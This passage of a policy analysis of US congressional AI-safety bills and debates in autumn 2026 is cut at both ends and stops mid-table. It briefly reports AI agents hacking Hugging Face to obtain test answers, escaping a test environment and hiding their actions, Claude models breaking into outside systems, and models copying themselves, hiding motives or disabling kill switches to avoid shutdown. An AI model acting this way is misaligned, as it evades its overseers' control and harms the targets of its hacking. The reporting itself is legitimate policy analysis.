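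Schlangen's broader complaint, that the bill punishes systems for what they could do, is weaker, because any rule meant to prevent a catastrophe has to apply before it happens. The bill's problem is that it is vague. A researcher can't easily tell which of a model's abilities "could lead to" superintelligence, and the penalty for a reckless guess is prison.

### Liability for hacking agents and defective products

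In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup, to get the answers to a test of their hacking ability. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had broken out of the test environment and tried to hide what they had done. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, was poorly suited to such a case. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human offenders.

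Hawley, who chairs that subcommittee, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the day before the hearing. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported its introduction on October 1, with the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy as the other sponsor. The bill would amend the hacking law to make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable. According to 葉, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

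"Should have known" is a demanding standard for a crime. Under the wording that 葉 describes, a prosecutor could charge a company that had carelessly missed a risk. Hawley had talked about reckless design, which normally means that a company saw a risk and ignored it. Murphy said that executives could face prison.

Both the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases under the bill, so a president could not suspend it as easily as Trump suspended the TikTok law. The bill also needs no new agency, which should make it easier for a right-wing populist to support than the Sanders-Casar bill. But it did not immediately win over Hawley's Republican colleagues. At the hearing, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa both stressed the need to stay ahead of China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

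The bill gives developers a strong reason to contain agents that could attack a hospital or a bank, but it relies on the threat of punishment and sets no standard in advance. Ohm wanted Congress to go further and adopt strict liability, under which a developer would pay for the harm its system caused even if it had been careful. Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, which might catch the problem earlier.

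The AI LEAD Act, Hawley's bill with Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when one causes harm. Under the bill's text, any person or class of persons could bring a claim. The U.S. attorney general could also sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary. In a statement published by the committee, Hawley compared the product to a defective toy car, whose maker a parent can sue if it injures a child.

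This is mainly a user-protection rule, since its clearest effect would be to compensate individuals. It could also encourage a frontier developer to test more, but in a catastrophe it would have the same limits as the chatbot suits, because both rely on liability.

### A kill switch from outside the populist wings

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded to the attack on Hugging Face with the AI Kill Switch Act. Neither is a populist in the sense used here. Their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a leading developer to shut down a dangerous model or limit how much it runs, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The department would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers would also have to report incidents,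 and each violation could cost up to $20 million.

To ensure that companies could carry out the order, the bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut their models down at short notice. Semafor pointed out that this could be difficult, because models that anticipate a shutdown may copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch, and researchers have caught models trying all three. A switch that worked in a drill might still fail on a model that resists being shut down.

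The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of what each bill would add.

- The Lieu-Moran bill would have required OpenAI to report it and allowed the government to order the models shut down.
- The Hawley-Murphy bill would have made OpenAI liable if its safeguards were unreasonable. The company was testing the agents' hacking ability, so it could hardly say that it had not suspected they might have any.
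- The Hawley-Blumenthal bill might have produced a warning beforehand, but it would not have required a report afterward or stopped OpenAI from running the agents internally.
- The Sanders-Casar bill would probably have made it illegal to possess them.

Three of the bills give the government power over particular models or companies, through an order, a fine or a charter. Lieu and Moran's bill is the most modest of these, but it is the only one aimed directly at the first hours of an emergency. The populist sponsors have put more effort into punishing a company or keeping it from building the system.

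### Job losses and electricity bills

Two more of Hawley's bills are plainly about who gains and who loses from AI. One, proposed with Warner, would track the jobs that AI eliminates. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls Warner a moderate. The other, proposed with Blumenthal, would keep the cost of powering data centers off household electricity bills.

The reporting bill would give Congress figures on AI-related layoffs. Those figures could later justify compensating people or slowing layoffs, but the bill itself would do neither, and the figures would not show whether a model was safe. Their quality would depend on what employers were willing to attribute to AI. A company that wants to look modern might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, while one that fears bad publicity might blame a weak economy.

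The electricity bill would have a more immediate effect because it would make data centers, or the companies behind them, pay costs that utilities now sometimes spread over all their customers. Understanding AI quotes Hawley as saying that people at home are "very, very concerned" about this. Microsoft and other large companies have already promised not to pass on these costs. A law would make that promise binding, but the companies could afford to comply and keep building.

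### The data-center moratorium as a hard case

Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a much blunter restriction on data centers in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building new AI data centers or upgrading existing ones until Congress passed further laws. It defines an AI data center as any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models at scale. The definition also includes any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or racks that draw a lot of power, whatever its purpose, so it could include a supercomputer that forecasts the weather.

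The moratorium would end only when Congress had enacted laws that did all of the following and expressly ended it.

- The government reviews and approves AI products before release.
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the companies' wealth.
- New data centers do not raise consumers' bills or worsen climate change.
- Affected communities can approve or reject a data center.
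- Data centers receive no subsidies and create union jobs.

The first of the three sorting questions is which harm the bill reduces, and the answer depends on which part of the bill one reads. Local campaigns mostly complain about electricity, water and land, but the bill's opening findings are largely warnings about lost jobs and dangerous AI. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites company heads and scientists who have called for a pause or said they would support one. The sponsors clearly wanted a safety measure as well as relief for ratepayers.

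The bill would help people who live near proposed sites, and it might help everyone else by slowing the growth of computing power. The moratorium would slow frontier developers by preventing them from adding capacity in the United States. It would not stop them, because they could keep running the data centers they already had. A company could train its next model by moving chips from serving customers to training, or by finding ways to train with fewer chips. The bill would not require anyone to examine AI models.

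A national moratorium might also move the computing power elsewhere. Understanding AI reported that after opposition led a developer to withdraw a project in Matthews, North Carolina, the developer proposed a similar one in Stokes County, about a hundred miles north. A national moratorium would prevent such moves within the United States, but companies could still build abroad. OpenAI had already announced a one-gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates, fifty times the bill's 20-megawatt threshold. If American companies built there instead, American households would have lower electricity bills, but the models would be just as capable and the United States might have less control over them.

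The bill would forbid the export of chips and other computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to meet the bill's whole list of conditions, including union jobs and community consent, so hardly any country would qualify, and the ban would apply to allies as well as China. If the government could enforce the ban, the moratorium would restrict computing power across much of the world. But many American-designed chips are made in Taiwan, other countries would have a strong incentive to make their own, and allies would immediately press for exemptions.

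The moratorium therefore falls into two classes. The construction freeze alone is mainly distributional, because it protects particular places and utility bills while leaving companies free to build elsewhere. Combined with effective export controls, it would also be safety-relevant, because it would limit what frontier developers could train. It would still be a crude safety rule, since it would restrict harmless and dangerous systems alike, and any testing it led to would depend on a later law.

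The moratorium makes more sense as a political device. Understanding AI suggests that it could rally people with different complaints, because opponents of data centers would get an immediate halt and everyone else would gain leverage over the next law. The same article quotes a forecaster who put the moratorium's chances at "less than zero". Hawley responded that its sponsors were addressing "the real concern people have", but Sanders had no Senate cosponsors when he introduced the bill. A Republican who backed it to protect households from higher utility bills would also have had to endorse union labor agreements and a climate test.

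### Who sponsors which class of rule

None of the eight bills had become law by early December 2026, and all will lapse when the Congress ends in January 2027. In the table, D, R and I stand for Democrat, Republican and independent.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main provisions | Class | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Compulsory federal testing; no release without taking part | Safety-relevant | Sent to Senate Commerce Committee |
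| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban, pause, new department, approval before release | Safety-relevant | Introduced September 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents | Safety-relevant | Introduced by October 1, 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Shutdown orders and incident reports | Safety-relevant | Introduced in the House |
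| AI LEAD Act | Durbin (D), Hawley (R) | Right to sue over harmful AI products | User-protection | Introduced in the Senate |
| Job-loss reporting bill | Hawley (R), Warner (D) | Tracking of jobs lost to AI | Distributional | Introduced in the Senate |
| Electricity-cost bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Keeps data centers' power costs off household bills | Distributional | Introduced in the Senate |
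| Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders (I), Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Halt to construction; export controls | Distributional and safety-relevant | Sent to Senate Commerce Committee |

No bill in any class has lead sponsors from both populist wings. Hawley leads or co-leads five, each with a Democrat not on the first section's list of populists. Sanders leads two, each with a House member from his own wing. The bill on AI agents comes closest, because Murphy, one of its lead sponsors, has urged Democrats to embrace economic populism. Counting him as a populist would raise the number of cross-wing bills on safety-relevant rules from zero to one.

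The result partly reflects how few people are involved, because Hawley is the only right-wing populist senator in the group and a joint Senate bill requires him and a left-wing populist to agree on a text. Lead sponsorship is also a strict test, since it leaves out members who sign on later. Populists on both sides have sponsored strong safety rules, though not yet the same ones. Of the seven bills with populist sponsors, three are mainly about safety and a fourth is partly about it, which suggests that populists are interested in more than who pays.

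Hawley and Sanders are closer on some points than their bills suggest. Both want the government to examine the inner workings of frontier models and worry about jobs, and Hawley's bill asks the Energy Department to consider licensing, a new agency and even nationalization. Hawley would gather evidence before Congress chose among such options, while Sanders would have Congress choose now.

In an interview released on November 11, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better ones, might win some Republican support in the new Congress, Reason reported. Such a bill could leave out the new department, an obvious obstacle for the right. Someone would still have to decide when a company's ordinary use of AI to write code had become recursive self-improvement, a term the Sanders-Casar bill mentions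 once without defining.

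## The attempt to pass a federal AI safety law in autumn 2026

Congress sometimes acts on a neglected subject after a crisis, and in September 2026 it faced something close to one over AI. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was one of several incidents. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Roll Call, AI companies also disclosed that their models had hacked government websites.

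Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI then warned publicly that the products they worked on could threaten humanity's existence. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reported that one of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Solender wrote that within a week, members of Congress had announced several new bipartisan efforts to regulate AI.

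Solender noted that the parties still cooperate most often in a crisis. The Congress that took office during the pandemic, days before the attack on the Capitol, passed large laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety with votes from both parties. President Biden wanted all three laws, whereas Trump wrote on September 14, 2026, that the danger of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". Supporters of an AI safety law also had no witnesses like the parents who had testified about chatbots, because the known targets of the hacks were companies and websites.

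### The demand for a vote

In mid-September Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on their bill for mandatory federal testing. According to Solender, they wrote that the hacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

The bill had been in Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee for almost a year. Cruz could have held a committee vote, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, could have tried to bring the bill to the floor, but both were busy with a draft of their own. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The House was about to recess for six weeks, until after the election. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats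 up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), but he kept to his schedule. The only AI measure he had scheduled concerned data centers' power costs.

In his post, Trump gave Republicans further reasons to wait. He argued that strong regulation would drive the AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy" and that China would do nothing to hold back its own.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a narrower bill that would require a "kill switch" controlled by the companies, unlike the switch in the Lieu-Moran bill, which the government could order them to use. He planned to ask for unanimous consent on September 16, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). He thought a broader AI bill was certainly impossible before the midterms and probably impossible in the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John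 Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, grouped his proposal with those of Hawley and Bernie Sanders and found no timetable for a vote on any of them.

### The Cruz-Klobuchar draft

The talks most likely to produce a law were between Cruz, Thune and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the negotiations. None of the three is a populist in the sense used here. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described the main terms on the basis of interviews with Senate aides and others close to the talks:

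- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe.
- A company could challenge that decision in federal court.
- States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological or nuclear weapons.

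Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) also reported that the commerce secretary might gain the power to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. That would give a court some evidence, but no standard for judging it.

The power to block a release would have made the law under negotiation stricter on the most important point than the testing bill from Hawley, a populist. His bill would have let a cooperative developer release a model whatever the tests found. However, the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

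The preemption was much narrower than the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025 and, unlike the moratorium, came with federal rules. But it covered the same subject as the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Rozen's sources did not list state laws on children or artists among those it would override. If the final text had left those laws alone, the draft would have removed two of the main reasons for the 2025 revolt while still overriding the state rules that matter most for catastrophic risk.

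The talks had already been delayed once. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that before the August recess Cruz had canceled a markup, a meeting at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, because he wanted to concentrate on child safety. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go.

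Stan says the main fight was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts who would verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the national laboratories to check whether models could help with biological weapons, nuclear weapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. Cruz said he wanted to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". That description left out hacking by AI agents, the threat that had first alarmed Congress.

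By September 29 the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

The negotiators failed to agree on the draft, though no outsider vetoed it. They had little time, since the Senate expected to spend only three weeks in Washington before the election and the House only one. Democrats also had reason to hold out for better terms, because they had a good chance of controlling Congress in January. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that AI companies were bracing for that outcome.

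### Warner's bill and the White House accord

On the same day, Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main provisions. An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

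The federal government already had a voluntary review of new models, under an executive order Trump had signed earlier in 2026. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Senate Democrats complained that the administration was running it unpredictably and by opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Warner's bill would have made early access compulsory and lengthened it from 30 days to 45.

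The bill also required more time before release than Sen. Mark Warner's previous one. That earlier version, summarized in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), would have given the National Security Agency a model's weights 21 days before release and fined companies at least $100,000 a day for noncompliance. A July text from Warner's office (2026) defined a frontier model by the dangerous tasks it could perform, either as built or after modification. This definition would go out of date more slowly than Hawley's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, but developers would find it harder to know beforehand whether the law applied to them.

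Cruz objected, which was enough to defeat the request. He gave four reasons:

1. The bill would put too much authority in the hands of the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges", probably meaning federal courts, as in his own draft.
2. A federal standard also had to deal with the "patchwork of state laws".
3. The United States was in an economic and ideological race with China.
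4. Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

The complaint about haste was partly reasonable, because Warner's bill did not have a number yet. But Cruz had been negotiating his own draft in private, and his committee had had plenty of time to debate the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in public.

Warner said every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act, and Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety. The September warnings had produced agreement on the need for some law, but not on preemption or the powers of a federal agency, and a bill has to settle both. Warner said he would keep pushing the bill after the election (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

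While Cruz was objecting, Trump and Johnson were having lunch with the heads of the technology companies. The lunch led to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document signed by Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding".

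The signatories disagreed about what the document committed them to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to the text, it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The accord may be worth something, because outside evaluators could improve safety if the companies gave them real access. Its immediate effect on Congress was to give Johnson an alternative to a bill. Outside the White House, he praised the industry's principles and committed only to further deliberation. Brian Schatz, who cosponsored Warner's bill, asked on the Senate floor whether companies preparing for the largest stock offerings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of profit. The New York Times gave a partial answer that afternoon when it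 reported, according to Basu, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Hawley's hearing on September 30

Hawley held a hearing on AI agents the next day. He had just called in The Washington Post, on national-security grounds, for mandatory testing before release, and Roll Call named him as the only Republican known to support such a requirement for frontier models. The hearing showed that few of his Republican colleagues would go that far.

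| Senator | Position at the hearing |
|---|---|
| Josh Hawley (R), chair | The makers of a recklessly designed agent should answer for the harm it does |
| Rick Scott (R) | The Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life", so the country must stay competitive in AI |
| Joni Ernst (R) | AI brings fears as well as benefits, but the country must keep innovating and not fall behind China |
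| Ashley Moody (R) | Fraud and harm to children are the main worries; asked about transparency, information sharing and incident reports |
| Andy Kim (D), senior Democrat | Voluntary commitments are not enough |
| Richard Blumenthal (D) | Congress should pass the testing bill he wrote with Hawley |

On the main question of whether to bind the companies, Hawley was closer to both Democrats than to Scott or Ernst. Moody was somewhere in between. She did not endorse Hawley's bills, but Roll Call reported that she asked witnesses about legislative options, and incident reporting would be a safety-relevant rule if Congress required it.

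Four Republicans at one hearing are a small sample, and others in the party held a wider range of views. Thom Tillis told reporters that the industry could develop its own rules and some form of certification. Kennedy wanted his company-controlled switch, and Cruz was discussing giving the government power to block models. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, described lawmakers as "all over the map" even within their own parties. Other Republicans also wanted Congress to act, but Hawley was isolated in wanting both compulsory testing and criminal liability.

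The hearing also showed the limits of his position. His subcommittee covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. He could question witnesses there, but the testing bill was in Cruz's committee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear; the company said the invitation had arrived only five days earlier.

Some of the advice did not depend on Hawley's party. Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, said that state liability law and the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil cases against AI companies. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wanted developers to preserve their agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes as it works, so that investigators could reconstruct what an agent had done and why.

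That same Wednesday, Cruz blocked a bill from fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over AI deepfakes. He objected when she asked the Senate to pass it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz had now blocked both a Democrat's AI safety rule and a Republican's rule to protect users.

### Who wrote the bills

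Populists helped write two of the four main safety proposals before the Senate that month.

| Proposal | Lead authors | Populist among them? | Who stopped or stalled it | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing bill | Hawley, Blumenthal | Yes, on the right | Cruz, Thune and Johnson, by not scheduling it | Johnson cited innovation; Cruz and Thune were writing their own bill |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders, Casar | Yes, on the left | Party leaders, by not scheduling it | Trump and Johnson opposed even much milder rules |
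| Catastrophic-risk draft | Cruz, Klobuchar, Thune | No | The negotiators | How far to go, and who would run the tests |
| Warner's bill | Warner, Schatz | No | Cruz | Agency power, state laws, China and haste |

The populists drew public attention but did not hold the committee chair. Blaming them for the failure would be wrong, because the two proposals without a populist author did no better. Klobuchar and Warner, experienced negotiators with moderate reputations, ran into the same disputes over federal power and state law.

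The shock produced new bills and a White House meeting, and it led Cruz to say publicly that he wanted to act. But it did not change who controlled the schedule, nor did it persuade President Trump, the most powerful populist in Washington, who remained on the opposite side from Hawley and Sanders.

### Proposals after the election

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, and by December members were preparing for the new Congress. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that Sanders had declared a national emergency over AI and asked both chambers to pause advanced systems and ban superintelligence.

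Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst whom few would call a populist, also supported a pause. She compared AI to nuclear power and proposed a joint House and Senate committee on AI safety, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Congress created in 1946. Because that committee could send bills to both chambers, a modern version might turn agreement into law faster. But it might also promote the industry it oversaw, as critics accused the atomic energy committee of doing before Congress abolished it in 1977.

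In the House, the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer joined Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI Kill Switch Act, to launch an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Newsweek called it the first congressional caucus specifically about the safety and security risks of advanced AI. A caucus is an informal group that cannot hold a bill or send one to the floor, but it can help members agree on a text before a committee takes it up. Research on cosponsorship suggests that members who have worked together are more likely to do so again. Whitesides rejected the choice between doing nothing and banning AI, so the caucus is unlikely to adopt Sanders's bill.

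Thomas Massie, who is about to leave the House, expected little from the effort. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, arguing that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the campaigns of the legislators who pass those laws.

### Chip exports and the defense bill

The AI measure with the best chance of passing before January was aimed at China. On December 3, Congress was considering using the annual defense bill to tighten limits on exports of advanced AI chips, and lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The administration had already issued its own rule in November, which required licenses for advanced chips in data centers anywhere that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law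 firm Morrison Foerster reported.

Like the TikTok law, the restriction has a foreign target and a must-pass bill to carry it, but it would cost Nvidia, a powerful American company, some of its sales. Populists disagree about it. Elizabeth Warren has pressed Nvidia's chief executive over chips reaching China, while Massie considers such controls futile.

Chip limits could improve safety indirectly, although they would not require anyone to test a model. They could weaken one of the main objections to every domestic bill that autumn, which was that regulation would let China win. In a post that Newsweek quotes, Amodei wanted export controls and better laboratory security to "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies". In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a larger lead allows the leader to take more care but does not force it to, and American companies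 could instead use the extra time to build faster.

### What Democratic control will change

In January 2027 Democrats will choose the Speaker, the Senate majority leader and the committee chairs. For AI, the most important change is probably at the Senate Commerce Committee, where Cantwell could replace Cruz. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the six-point framework she released on October 7. Under the framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, would set standards for frontier models. The government and outside groups would test those models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers complied.

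Cantwell's framework would also require developers to report serious incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement". Greg Casar, a populist, has proposed a "skinny bill" on the same problem, but he would start with a prohibition, while Cantwell, a committee leader, would start with reporting. The framework has no legislative text yet and leaves the penalties to be decided later. It goes well beyond the voluntary testing standards Cantwell supported earlier in 2026, when she cosponsored a bill by the Indiana Republican Todd Young.

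In January 2027, Cruz will lose his power as chair to keep a bill from a committee vote. He will still be able to object, as he did to Warner's request, because any senator can. Supporters will therefore need floor time and 60 votes to end debate.

Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 needed to advance a bill in the Senate. Four Republicans (Hawley, Kennedy, Young and Cruz) have each supported some federal role in AI safety, but Hawley wants compulsory testing, Kennedy wants a switch controlled by the companies, Young wants voluntary standards, and Cruz wants to preempt state laws. A bill that satisfied all four might lose Democrats who want to protect those laws. The Democratic majority could vote to abolish the 60-vote rule for legislation, but the president could still veto the bill.

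Control of the committees will matter more for investigation. A committee majority can subpoena documents and witnesses without the president's consent, so an executive who turned down Hawley's invitation could find the next one harder to refuse. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) forecasts tougher oversight and possibly a federal standard, but not an end to differing state laws. Investors also seem to have expected some change, since technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the election. Share prices fall for many reasons, however, so the drop is weak evidence about any particular bill.

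Overriding a veto would take the votes of eleven Republican senators and two-thirds of the House. The Democrats have a better chance if they write a bill that Trump would find awkward to reject, or attach one to a defense or funding bill that he needs. The White House accord may help them, because Trump has already signed it and it endorses outside evaluators and independent board oversight and accepts that such steps might one day become law. A bill that made those commitments compulsory would be weaker than Cantwell's framework and much weaker than the Sanders-Casar ban, and Republicans would probably ask for preemption in return.

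## What the coalition's organisers and critics say

On September 15, 2026, Greg Casar said that Congress was "closer than ever to breaking the dam" on AI protections (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Two weeks later, the Senate talks on a catastrophic-risk law stalled. Organizers have reason to sound hopeful, because few people join a losing campaign, and their opponents have reason to call the alliance a fraud. Their statements are good evidence of what people in the alliance want and where they disagree, but poor evidence of how Congress will vote. Many of the most prominent speakers on the issue, including Steve Bannon, have no vote there.

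### The Pro-Human Declaration and Assembly

The fullest statement of the alliance's aims is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its organizer, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit founded in 2014 that campaigns against large-scale risks from new technologies. Hardin (2026) writes in the institute's own announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, that the participants wrote the text in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. More than 900 people and 313 organizations have signed, including Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the American Federation of Teachers and the Institute for Family Studies.

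Its 33 principles cover all three classes of rule:

- **Safety-relevant:** no superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it; off-switches; no systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown.
- **Distributional:** no AI monopolies, no bailouts, and a broad sharing of the wealth that AI creates.
- **User-protection:** tests of chatbots for effects such as suicidal thinking before companies offer them to the public, and no emotional manipulation of children.

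The declaration also calls for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, so safety is clearly more than an afterthought for its signatories. But it leaves out the questions that have divided Congress, including which agency would enforce the rules, whether they would override state laws, and what to do about China. In the spatial model, both populists could sign such a document because it doesn't specify how far left or right the eventual bill would be.

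Even so, one large supporter, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, endorsed only "the spirit" of the principles and attached its own list, which includes stronger collective bargaining and a say for workers in AI research. Some conservative signatories would presumably reject that list.

The alliance also depends heavily on one organizer, and its signatories, though varied, did not find one another independently. The institute produced the declaration, planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements supporting AI regulation, and hosted the September conference. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* noted that one of the institute's employees also signed the letter from Trump's allies in May.

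Several hundred people attended the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Axios had listed speakers including Jacob Coxon, Marsha Blackburn, union leaders, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and the head of the National Association of Evangelicals. Bernie Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie". Bannon spoke next and said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Their strongest common ground was distrust of the AI companies, as it had been when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state laws.

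They agreed less on remedies. Casar won vigorous applause by proposing to ban systems "too powerful for humans to control". But Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, thought the House members' speeches mainly showed how divided Congress was. Bannon said Congress would take too long and the president should act.

Megan Garcia, the Florida mother who sued Character.AI, told Axios that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good Kids Online Safety Act. "We don't trade lives," she said. Blackburn's package with the White House is roughly that bargain. Garcia's remark suggests that some parents would refuse it, though she speaks for only part of their movement.

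### A treaty with Beijing or a quarantine

Sanders and Bannon disagree most sharply about China. Sanders asked Trump to use a summit with President Xi Jinping the following week to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In April, he had held a public discussion with American and Chinese scientists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused him of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", Responsible Statecraft reported. Sanders replied that if Trump could meet Xi, the two countries' scientists could talk too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

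Bannon wants to first "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party, then regulate American companies. He would stop legal chip sales, smuggling and the theft of American technology. His position goes well beyond AI. A year earlier, he had called for the United States to "hard decouple" from China, which he considers the country's greatest external threat (Stepman, 2025, *Bannon Urges Hard Decoupling From China, Calls It ‘Existential’ Threat*).

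Sanders and Bannon are both answering the objection that regulation would help China win the AI race. Speaker Mike Johnson had just told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Sanders would have both countries stop, while Bannon would hold China back so that the United States could regulate AI without falling behind.

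Both plans have serious gaps. A treaty needs a way to check what happens inside Chinese data centers and the cooperation of a president who said that weekend that "whoever wins AI, wins". A quarantine works only as long as China can't smuggle enough chips or make its own. It also gives Beijing a reason to develop AI faster and doesn't oblige American companies to use their lead to work on safety.

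Sanders's bills are closer to Bannon's position than Sanders's speeches are. The export ban in his data-center moratorium would surely apply to China at present. But China could end that ban by adopting similar rules, while Bannon has offered China no way to end his cutoff. A negotiator might offer to lift the cutoff in exchange for a treaty, but Bannon does not seem interested in such a trade.

The table sets out which measures could survive this disagreement, judging by the positions the two men have taken.

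| Measure | Sanders's approach | Bannon's approach | Could both support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
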